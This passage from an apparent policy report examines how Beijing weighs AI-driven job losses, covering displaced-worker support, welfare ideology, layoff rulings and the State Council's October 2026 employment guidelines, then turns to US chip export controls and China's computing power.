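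The government has paid more than this per worker before. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million coal workers who lost their jobs, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. In Wuhai, a coal city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement, severance and overdue wages, and nobody reported any petitions. At the combined central and local rate, supporting 14.3 million people would cost about 2.2 trillion yuan, or nearly 8% of public spending. Wuhai also attracted chemical companies, which eventually employed more people than coal did. A city where many accountants lose their jobs may not find a similar replacement industry.

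Liu's scheme would be harder to administer than to fund. The coal workers had lost their jobs at mines that officials could identify. An office worker would have to show that she lost her job because of AI, rather than the property slump or a bad manager, and her employer would have reason to blame something else. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on why a company cut the job. Neither scheme helps people who never get hired, unless the government drops the requirement that recipients have paid contributions.

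Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the state-run trade union federation, has suggested ways to make companies pay. He pointed to practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan, including additional taxes of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits and a rule that a company may replace no more than 30% of the workers in a single position. The tax would raise money without help from bankrupt cities, but it would also reduce the savings that lead companies to adopt AI.

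### Jobs in state companies

The state could give people jobs instead of money. Perhaps 50 million people are already on some kind of government-funded payroll, and some regions require at least half of state companies' recruits to be recent graduates. Helen Qiao, Bank of America's chief Greater China economist, expects these companies to keep taking on some social responsibility and so cushion the effect of AI on graduates.

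A permanent job costs much more than a year of benefits. If state companies hired an extra million graduates every year at an annual salary of 100,000 yuan each, and all of them stayed, the cost would be 100 billion yuan in the first year and 1 trillion in the tenth. State companies laid off workers in the late 1990s partly to escape this sort of burden.

Temporary jobs are cheaper but may only delay unemployment. Stephen G. cites a 2023 study which found that employment rose when companies received government subsidies, but the gains had reversed a year later. He also quotes an anonymous online account of a company that has to hire hundreds of graduates it doesn't need, most of whom leave or lose their jobs within a year. Such make-work would lower the youth unemployment rate each summer but wouldn't give many graduates a career.

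### Is Xi's objection about money?

Xi made his best-known attacks on welfare before ChatGPT existed, while he was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality. In 2021 he said China must "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". He also criticised Latin American governments whose generosity had, in his view, created "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". Sheehan cites a 2021 speech and a 2022 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The article may also be a 2021 speech, since *Qiushi* published a speech on common prosperity in May 2022 that CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates to December 2021.

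Part of his objection is financial. Xi told local governments to act "within their capacity" and to avoid "excessive guarantees", according to Quartz's *Lying flat is not in Xi Jinping's vision for China*. Citizens who get used to a benefit will be angry if the state withdraws it, a serious worry for a party whose support depends on its performance. ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping Says He Wants to Spread China’s Wealth More Equitably* attributes the lack of major policy changes in 2022 to shrinking public finances.

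But even in 2021, when growth was strong and land sales were near their peak, the leadership warned against welfare. Han Wenxiu, a Party official, told reporters that August that China must not fall into "the trap of welfarism", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s common prosperity push does not mean ‘killing the rich’, official says*. The government also finds money for its higher priorities. Its main tax and fee reductions and refunds for innovation and manufacturing came to 2.86 trillion yuan in 2025, almost 18 times the basic benefits paid to unemployed people. Officials may well believe that these tax breaks create jobs, but they have chosen to support companies over households.

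Sheehan also suspects that ideology plays a part. He suggests that a man who rose through a brutally competitive system is unlikely to favour handouts, though he calls the idea "somewhat hand-wavy".

A basic income of just 500 yuan a month for 1.4 billion people would cost 8.4 trillion yuan a year, or 29% of general public spending, so Beijing could reject it on cost alone. Insurance for displaced workers would cost far less, and the coal programme suggests that the leadership will pay people who have lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Xi seems to object mainly to lasting income without work. If AI made China much richer, the cost would matter less, but Xi's objection would remain.

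### Signs of a softer line in 2026

Xi's language was milder in March 2026, when he asked officials at the legislature's annual meeting to work out how to raise incomes and "further raise the standards of basic public services and social security". In the remarks that Cai quotes, he did not name a sum or mention a basic income. That month, a *People's Daily* commentary on AI and jobs described lifelong learning and other education plans as a safety net for workers. Sheehan notes that none of these plans involves redistributing money.

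The Party has also given Cai prominent places to publish. Besides the *Study Times* article, he wrote about income distribution in *Qiushi*, and Jia says in *Cai Fang on Beijing's income equality playbook* that he managed to include some of his warnings about AI there. Editors at these publications probably wouldn't print an idea that the leadership had completely ruled out. But they also print ideas that leaders only want to test, and Cai's retreat from a basic income to a larger minimum allowance suggests that he knows the limits of what he can propose.

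Spending on the unemployed has risen sharply, but mainly under the existing rules. The State Council's October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment call for eligible people to receive unemployment benefits in full and on time, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The article describes only training and help with finding work for graduates who have never had an insured job.

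## What has Beijing done when automation and jobs conflicted?

When AI has visibly threatened jobs, Beijing has temporarily slowed its use, warned employers and made dismissals more expensive, but it has not slowed the development of AI models. Most of its job protections are requests to companies. These protections work best against machines that need a permit, such as robotaxis, and much less well against office software, which a company can install without telling anyone.

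### How officials came to worry

In early 2024, Sheehan asked about 12 Chinese specialists who advise on government regulation and company policy to rank seven AI risks over the coming decade by how much each worried them. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, jobs came second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five.

Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific". He did not select the participants at random, and they may not have ranked the risks as they really see them. With only a dozen people in a group, a few changes of mind can move a risk several places. The result is still some evidence, because official documents changed in the same direction over those two years.

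He thinks officials were relaxed at first because of what they had lived through. Chinese output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while old industries closed and new ones opened. A leader who is now 60 saw most people come out of that upheaval much richer and could easily assume AI would turn out the same way.

World Journal's *WSJ：中國政府要求企業發展AI 但不要裁員* relays a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that vice-premier He Lifeng asked technology companies, banks and carmakers in the summer of 2025 how AI was affecting their staffing. Some answered that AI might create new jobs over the next few years, but that full adoption could eliminate 30% or more of existing ones. The warnings left He "shaken", according to Semafor's summary of the same report. This makes the rumour Sheehan heard about He more credible, though both accounts may come from the same people.

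A 30% cut spread over five years would average 6% of those companies' jobs a year. If cuts of that size happened across the cities, they would be several times what retirements could absorb. But a few big companies were describing what full use of AI might do. They had not announced plans, and they can probably adopt AI faster than most employers.

AI developers were making similar predictions in public. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a DeepSeek spokesperson said that if AI succeeds, it could replace the vast majority of human jobs, Stephen G. reports. The spokesperson wanted AI companies to tell people which jobs might go first.

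The Party also worries about public anxiety over AI. In early 2026 many Chinese people rushed to try OpenClaw, an AI agent, partly because they feared falling behind. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded that "technological anxiety" must be controllable too, and told online platforms to stop spreading the message that people who don't use AI will be left behind. Some official statements about protecting jobs may therefore be meant mainly to calm people.

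### The Wuhan robotaxis

Chinese policy advisers trace much of the new concern to Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in 2024. In late June a local taxi company published a letter about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling incomes. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had been taking the drivers' passengers for years, but readers focused on the parts about robotaxis. The company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, the usual Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood.

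About two weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian in Wuhan. The pedestrian was jaywalking and was not seriously hurt, and opinion online was split. The accident still drew more people into the argument about rice bowls, which became one of the top topics on Chinese social media.

Taxi drivers also petitioned the city to restrict the service, according to Scanlon. Then, for several months in the second half of 2024, the authorities stopped approving new autonomous vehicles for Baidu and held up its expansion into more cities.

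Sheehan heard a more dramatic version, in which taxi drivers organised a "strike" against the robotaxis, supposedly hailing them and cancelling at the last minute until the system was paralysed. He searched for a record of this and found none. Censors may have removed it, though he says they are seldom so thorough. He gives the story some credence because an online row seems too small to have changed official thinking so much, and because the Party pays close attention to collective action. But he is inferring the strike from the official reaction it is supposed to explain. The letter, the petition and the public anger could explain a pause of a few months without a strike.

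He has better evidence that the Wuhan episode mattered. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy told him independently that it had made officials take job losses, and the public's fear of them, seriously.

Baidu resumed expanding after the pause, and in late 2025 it reported that the service covered 22 cities, including some outside China. Scanlon cites Wuhan as evidence that visible job losses can force "meaningful policy retreats". The retreat delayed Baidu's growth by some months, but the company kept the business. The authorities were evidently willing to slow the expansion of robotaxis to calm the drivers, but not to abandon it.

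There may have been other, less publicized cases. One industry representative told Scanlon in Beijing in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. Nobody else has confirmed this.

Beijing had already made delivery platforms change their software to protect workers. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu reported on riders who broke traffic rules because an algorithm gave them too little time for each delivery. In the summer of 2021 regulators told the platforms to loosen the time limits and make sure riders earned at least the minimum wage. In both cases the public could see who was being hurt, and officials only had to deal with a few large companies.

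### Making dismissals harder

Office workers are spread across many more employers, so officials have relied on private warnings and labour law. In late 2025 the labour ministry told employers, especially technology companies with young staff, not to lay people off because of AI, according to World Journal. Companies already needed regulators' approval for large layoffs. They now also have to explain their reasons and, in some cases, prove that AI has not replaced the workers. The warnings were informal, so it is unclear how many companies received them or what happens to those that ignore them.

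In a Beijing arbitration case, a technology company had replaced a man surnamed Liu with an automated system in 2024, after he had collected map data for it for 15 years. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if there has been "a material change in the objective circumstances" on which it was based, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrator disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt AI, while a material change has to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a new government policy. The company had to pay Liu 791,815 yuan.

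World Journal and Scanlon call this a court ruling, but Sheehan and Stephen G. describe it as an arbitration decision. The second description fits Chinese procedure, since workers generally have to go to arbitration before they can sue.

Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a model case in December 2025 and advised employers to first try changing the contract, retraining the worker or offering another post. Scanlon compares model cases to binding precedent in the United States. But a Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. thinks arbitrators in Beijing will use the case only as a reference, and that it could influence decisions in other provinces, especially in the north.

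A court in Hangzhou has also ruled against an employer in a dispute over AI. Semafor reports that a court, which it does not name, recently ruled that companies cannot lay off employees on AI grounds. The rule is narrower than it sounds, at least if judges reason as the Beijing arbitrator did, because a company could still let a fixed-term contract expire, negotiate a departure or blame weak sales.

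The financial penalty is also modest for a company that saves a lot by using AI. Under the Labour Contract Law, severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and double that if the dismissal is unlawful. Suppose the 500 clerks in the earlier example had each worked for five years at 6,000 yuan a month. Dismissing them would cost 15 million yuan if done lawfully and 30 million if not. If replacing them raises the company's profit by 24 million yuan a year, the company would recover the higher sum in 15 months.

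Many workers would not claim the money. Users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, say people avoid arbitration because it is tedious and a record of it could put off future employers. But a friend of Sheehan's told him that workers often bring such cases and win, and hundreds of thousands of labour disputes reach Chinese courts each year, which suggests that many people do use the law.

Employers can also avoid the question by hiring differently. Stephen G. mentions short-term contracts and labour dispatch, in which an agency formally employs the worker. *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, by Liu Xing, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan, examines online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024. It finds that when a company's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the share of flexible staff in its labour demand was 1.13 percentage points higher. AI had simplified some tasks, so for people with little education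 or experience, companies advertised fewer full-time jobs and a greater number of flexible ones. The effect is small and predates the Beijing decision, but it shows that these companies already had a cheaper way of employing people that gives workers less protection against dismissal.

If dismissals become more expensive, managers also have more reason to stop recruiting instead, which none of these rules prevents.

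### From one clause to eighteen tasks

Alongside the adoption targets in its AI Plus programme of August 2025, the State Council used one clause to tell officials to strengthen assessments of employment risk, steer innovation towards fields with more potential to create jobs and reduce AI's impact on employment. Hunan province repeated these instructions in its own AI plan that October, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

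A couple of months after AI Plus, a standards group completed a national standard with guidance on assessing how generative AI applications affect jobs. The standard is very general and voluntary. Sheehan had expected the assessments to come to nothing, but now thinks the standard could be a first step. Regulators first asked for labels on AI-generated content in 2021 but hardly enforced this. They then added detail until they had a firm rule in autumn 2025. If job assessments develop at the same speed, they will become binding in about 2029.

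Official descriptions of the problem became blunter too. In September 2025, China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The first version, a year earlier, had described AI as "transforming traditional views on employment".

More senior bodies then took up the issue. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for better assessments of employment effects. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was drafting a document on AI and jobs, according to *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026). The March five-year plan briefly discusses dealing with the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment. At that month's legislative session, delegate Ma Yide proposed a formal system for assessing those effects. China's AI rules still dealt mainly with content, data and ethics,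 and had no systematic early warning about jobs, according to *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*.

In June the State Council published a separate employment plan for 2026 to 2030. Caixin Global (2026) notes that the plan's title includes the phrase "employment-first strategy", which is stronger than the "employment promotion" of earlier plans. In the Chinese text, the State Council links employment to the country's long-term order and makes avoiding the risk of large-scale unemployment its "bottom line".

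The plan is less precise about how to do this. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc xây dựng cơ chế đánh giá tác động của AI*, the State Council set no numerical target for new urban jobs by 2030, though the previous plan had included one. It asked departments to study how to survey AI's effects on employment and give early warning of job losses. VnEconomy adds that officials want to follow the labour market more closely using data on industrial electricity use, social insurance and mobile payments. Insurance records could show within weeks that workers had stopped contributing, but not whether AI was the reason.

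The most detailed policy came on 23 October 2026, when the State Council's General Office published guidelines with 18 tasks in six areas. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists the areas, which range from creating jobs and training workers to social security and monitoring employment risks. Peking University economist Zhang Dandan told China Daily that Beijing had previously let technology advance and left the labour market to adjust, but now wanted to coordinate the two from the start. The Egyptian news site El Balad relayed her comments.

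### What binds companies and what only urges them

The guidelines are an "opinion", a type of document that instructs officials but is not a law. Several news reports made them sound stricter than they are. For example, NDTV Profit's *Layoffs To Labour Rights* says in its summary that companies "must" assess job losses and notify employees in advance. On advance notice, the Chinese text reproduced by the technology site ITHome says the state "encourages" companies to "explore" a buffer period before unemployment, during which they would warn affected workers and help them move to other jobs.

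| Provision | Key Chinese wording | What it requires of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous | 优先推广应用 ("give priority to promoting") | Nothing directly |
| Limit disruption in labour-intensive industries | 稳慎把握范围、力度、节奏 ("prudently manage the scope, intensity and pace") | Nothing specific |
| Give notice and a buffer period | 鼓励企业探索 ("encourage companies to explore") | Nothing, unless the company volunteers |
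| Assess employment risks | 就业风险评估 ("employment-risk assessment") | Possibly an assessment, for some projects |

The sentence on labour-intensive industries has no grammatical subject, as is common in Chinese policy documents, so it is unclear whether a ministry, a mayor or a factory owner is meant to manage the pace. Whoever is responsible is also meant to reduce the impact on workers "as far as possible", which can be interpreted in many ways.

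The assessments may have more effect. According to *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026), they apply to AI projects that are in areas with market-access requirements and could significantly affect jobs. Companies in these areas must meet the state's conditions before they can operate, so officials could hold back a project that would put too many people out of work. A textile company that installs accounting software would normally need no such permission.

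Other provisions require officials to include job losses from AI in their existing plans for responding to mass unemployment, UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* reports. This suggests that the State Council considers large losses possible. But the guidelines set no general obligations or specific deadlines for companies, according to EFE's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA para evitar pérdidas de* (2026).

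Stricter rules may follow. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told Lianhe Zaobao in *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* that he did not rule out future guidance on layoffs. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, the economic planning agency, has suggested regulating job losses that bring no benefit to society, according to Yicai Global. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised closer monitoring of the jobs AI replaces and a better safety net, but did not promise limits on replacing workers.

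### Can Beijing control the pace?

Beijing can probably slow the use of AI where it already issues permits or deals with a few large companies. Robotaxis, for example, need approval and are visible on the street. The state can also give direct orders to its own employers. Government-funded payrolls alone cover the equivalent of about a tenth of urban workers, and a ministry could tell the big state banks at short notice to keep their clerks.

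Private office work is much harder to control. Suppose two companies with 1,000 clerks each compete to run call centres. One gives its clerks a year's notice and keeps paying them while it retrains them. The other stops replacing people who leave and soon has 500 fewer clerks. If the second company saves 24 million yuan a year, it can charge less and win the first company's customers. A voluntary buffer period therefore puts employers who follow it at a disadvantage. A compulsory one would treat both companies alike, but only if inspectors could also tell when a company had stopped hiring because of AI.

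Sheehan suggests that Chinese manufacturers may be able to keep more workers than they could 25 years ago, because they now dominate many supply chains and foreign customers have fewer alternatives. That might help a battery maker with few rivals abroad, but it is less help to a clothing factory that competes with Vietnam and Bangladesh, or to any company whose main rival is also Chinese.

The state also has a reason to step in that no single company has. Xu points out that if every company uses AI to cut costs, workers may spend less and all the companies may lose sales. Each manager still gains by cutting first, so the problem needs a rule that covers every company.

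Local officials have little reason to enforce such a rule strictly. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) reports that the State Council told local governments to carry out the October guidelines according to local conditions. In Chongqing, those conditions include the city's 90% adoption target for 2030, set less than three months earlier. Because that target has a number and a date, it is much easier to show that a mayor missed it than to prove that he failed to manage the pace of AI "prudently".

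But central ministries also promote AI in factories. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* sets out in unusual detail how factories should use large models and AI agents, in industries from drugs to semiconductors. Many manufacturers employ large numbers of people, so the same plant could fall under one document that promotes AI and another that urges caution. Ching Kwan Lee, the sociologist who studied the state-enterprise layoffs, found a similar conflict in labour law. Beijing expected local governments both to protect workers and to attract business, and enforcement suffered.

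Freely downloadable models make control even harder. DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories publish the trained parameters of many of their models, so a company can run a copy on its own computers, and the 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover such internal use. Beijing could order the laboratories to stop publishing new models, but it could not recall the copies companies already have. It also doesn't currently want to stop publication. The introduction to the English translation of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) describes one aim of AI Plus as a "flourishing open-source AI ecosystem".

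Complete control may not be necessary. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see obstacles to layoffs as a way to slow the transition and gain time. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that the most useful thing China can do now is slow the replacement of workers, since nobody knows which new industries will employ those who are displaced. Zhang Dandan thinks China has some time, because companies take a while to make wide use of what AI can already do.

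Even a short delay could help. If AI would otherwise remove 3% of urban jobs a year for five years, spreading the same losses over 15 years would reduce them to 1% a year, about the most that retirements could absorb. But Beijing would have to slow adoption to a third of its pace across the whole economy, and so far it has only shown that it can hold back one robotaxi service for a few months. Beijing would also have less time with AGI. Companies now have to reorganise their work around software that can do some of a clerk's tasks, but a system that could do the whole job might need much less preparation.

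### Do any of the measures slow model development?

The job measures cover dismissals, the pace of adoption, worker training and data collection. None of them limits how large or capable a model may be, or how quickly a laboratory may train one. The Wuhan pause applied to vehicle approvals and did not stop Baidu from improving its driving software.

Several of the measures are meant to speed up AI development. In the October guidelines, the State Council also tells government investment funds to support AI companies and calls for high-quality open-source projects. It wants eastern provinces to develop the core AI industry and central and western ones to take on work such as data labelling, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業* (2026). Officials count on these companies for some of the new jobs, so they see a stronger AI industry as part of the employment policy.

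The instruction to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs could affect research. Zhang Dandan says the guidelines bring employment goals into every stage, starting with research and development. A ministry might, for example, fund a laboratory building an assistant for nurses but not one building a replacement for accountants, though both could use the same underlying model. Sheehan doubts that steering will achieve much, because companies profit from needing fewer workers and the government can influence them only slightly.

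Job protection could still slow AI developers indirectly. A company that has to keep its clerks will pay less for a model that could replace them, so strict limits on layoffs would leave developers with less money to spend on their next models. The loss of income is probably small as long as notice is voluntary and companies can stop hiring.

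## How do US chip export controls change the choice?

American export controls make a race to AGI much more expensive for China, while many everyday uses of AI remain affordable. But the controls can't fully explain why Beijing hasn't joined such a race. In 2026 it kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips from Chinese companies, even though Washington was willing to let them buy the chips. A leadership in a hurry to reach AGI would have had little reason to do that.

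### From the 2022 rules to November 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the official reasons. These were mainly concerns about military uses, such as weapons of mass destruction and faster military decisions, but also about human-rights abuses.

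In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on what China could buy and make, saying they would cover chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it announced further controls aimed at China's own chip production, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). These also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data.

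American policy on finished chips then changed several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 there, which is much more powerful than the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's best.

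The H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough chips, that the Chinese customer had adequate security and that an independent US laboratory had tested the product (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and the United States charged a 25% tariff on the chips passing through it (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

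Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, then pressed his staff to approve the H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Reuters, cited by Financial Express, reported that Washington cleared Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies to buy the chips. The New York Times found an empty building at the listed address of New Matrix, another company that passed the American review, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

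Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which US rules generally permitted, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. In mid-November 2026 the Trump administration moved to close this route. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies getting round the controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation). The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote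 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, so it restricts training large models much more than recommending products or videos.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. She didn't say why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

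### How much computing power does China have?

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures are from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, and they count chips by location. China's share by ownership is smaller, just over 5% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that this share has fallen over time.

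The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though this is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the computing power in the country, and China's total would be equivalent to about two million H100s, well below the five million in Sheehan's argument about scarce chips. Adding the smuggled chips would raise the ownership share to between 7% and 8%.

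Another way to compare countries is by the electricity their chips can draw. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11% and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031. This measure overstates the computing power of a country with less efficient chips, because they use more electricity for the same calculation.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these shares suggest. TIME, using Epoch AI's data, reports that they have trailed American models by seven months on average. That average covers past releases, so the gap in late 2026 may have been larger or smaller.

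The seven-month lag of Chinese models is surprisingly short, given that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the American total has grown at a similar rate, it was at China's present level about two years ago. By this rough calculation, Chinese models would trail by about two years if computing power alone determined quality. Chinese laboratories may have made up most of the difference by training more efficiently, learning from American models and renting chips abroad, and the November rule restricts only the last of these.

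### A more expensive race

Chinese buyers pay heavily for scarce chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At that price, 100,000 H200s would cost 75 billion yuan, up from about 25 billion a year earlier and more than the state's national AI fund of about 60 billion.

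The Chinese government could afford 75 billion yuan, which is less than 0.3% of yearly public spending. But an order that large would push the unofficial price up further, if sellers could fill it at all. Private laboratories have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese companies would therefore struggle to match American training budgets even without export controls.

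The shortage hurts ordinary applications less. A hospital can run a published model on one server with Chinese chips. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly planned to let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion (about 230 billion yuan). These cards are probably more useful for running models than for training the largest ones.

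AI applications need a lot of computing power when hundreds of millions of people use them. If every bank ran AI agents all day, running the models could take more chips than training them. The export controls therefore slow the spread of AI applications too, but they hold back frontier training more, because it needs tens of thousands of fast chips in one place.

A country that trails by seven months can also avoid some of the leading country's failed experiments. If China's leaders mainly want more productive factories and banks, it makes little sense to spend several times as much to get the same model seven months earlier. This strengthens the adoption-first reading of Chinese policy, but it also means the policy partly reflects the effect of US export controls on chip prices. If chips were cheap, the same leaders might fund a much larger effort to build frontier models.

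### More money for Chinese chips

Beijing was funding chipmakers before the controls, including through a national semiconductor fund it set up in 2014, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic processors while they could get better ones from Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason, and Beijing has since added procurement preferences and cheap electricity. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026.

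Even so, domestic production remains small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's output could still grow in that case. If Nvidia's output multiplies by 2.5 each year, 1% of its 2028 output would equal about 6% of its 2026 output, which is at least 50% more than Huawei's 2026 output.

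Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has no shortage of electricity for such sites. TIME describes energy as an American weakness and chips as the bottleneck for China.

More money can't quickly remove that bottleneck, because the controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips. A bigger subsidy might help Huawei hire engineers, but foreign companies still wouldn't be allowed to sell it those machines. China also has reasons beyond AI to build its own chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors, which go into cars and phones as well as data centres.

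Investment in chips changes who has a say in the decision, though it is weak evidence of whether leaders want AGI soon. Huawei, its suppliers and the officials who fund them benefit when Nvidia's chips stay out of China, and they can present this interest as national security.

### What Chinese leaders may infer from the controls

The October 2022 US chip export controls could have led China's leaders to conclude that advanced chips were more important than they had thought, since the United States gave up sales for its own companies to impose the controls.

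It is hard to separate the controls' effect on how seriously China's leaders took AI from the shock of ChatGPT, which came out less than eight weeks later. The Politburo mentioned AGI in April 2023, and regulators relaxed their draft rules on generative AI that July. The controls or alarm at ChatGPT could explain both steps equally well.

American officials now use more dramatic language. They put "American Super Intelligence Technology" in the title of the November 2026 release and call the hardware it covers "super intelligence (SI) chips". A Chinese official could conclude that Washington is racing for superintelligence, but the label may simply be the administration's new name for AI. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule removes controls on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights", though the Biden administration issued those controls for AI model weights.

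Washington's actions have also been inconsistent. It has allowed H200 sales to China, its main rival, in return for a 25% tariff, which it would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that those chips would decide the future. American officials also seem to disagree among themselves. BIS, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads that statement as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule.

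Chinese leaders can conclude more firmly that Washington may cut off chip supplies at any time. American policy on the H20 changed twice within four months, and sales of the H200 ended less than a year after Trump allowed them. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "countermeasures", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China's leaders could respond by building their own chips without becoming more eager for AGI.

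### Could scarce chips protect jobs?

Replacing workers with AI saves less money when computing power is expensive. In the earlier example, a company that dismisses 500 clerks saves 43.9 million yuan a year in wages and contributions and pays 20 million for its AI system, so it gains about 24 million a year. Suppose half of that 20 million goes to computing, and the price of computing triples, as the price of H200 servers did. The system would then cost 40 million yuan and the company would gain only about 4 million a year, so many managers would decide to wait.

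Beijing has few ways to slow automation in private offices, but a chip shortage affects all companies at once, without Beijing having to inspect them. If a shortage delayed the spread of AI by a few years, more of the jobs AI replaces could end when workers retire rather than through layoffs.

But a chip shortage makes AI more expensive both when it replaces workers and when it helps them, as a model for doctors in a poor county would. It also gives laboratories a strong reason to make models that need less computing power, as DeepSeek did. A model cheap enough for a small clinic is also cheap enough to replace clerks, so after a few years the controls could make simple office work easier to automate.

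The chip shortage probably protects jobs most from AI agents that work for hours on difficult tasks, since these use far more computing power than a chatbot answering one question. The same would apply to AGI if it needed enormous computing power.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. Economists would normally compare companies that face the shortage with similar ones that don't, but the controls apply to the whole country. The fall in advertisements for editors and customer-service staff also shows that the controls did not prevent some early losses. Chinese officials have no reason to welcome a delay they can't direct, because even if they wanted AI to spread more slowly in call centres, they would still want plenty of chips for weapons research and factories.

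### Why does Beijing turn Nvidia chips away?

Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip soon after Washington allowed its sale to China again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then urged companies to avoid it.

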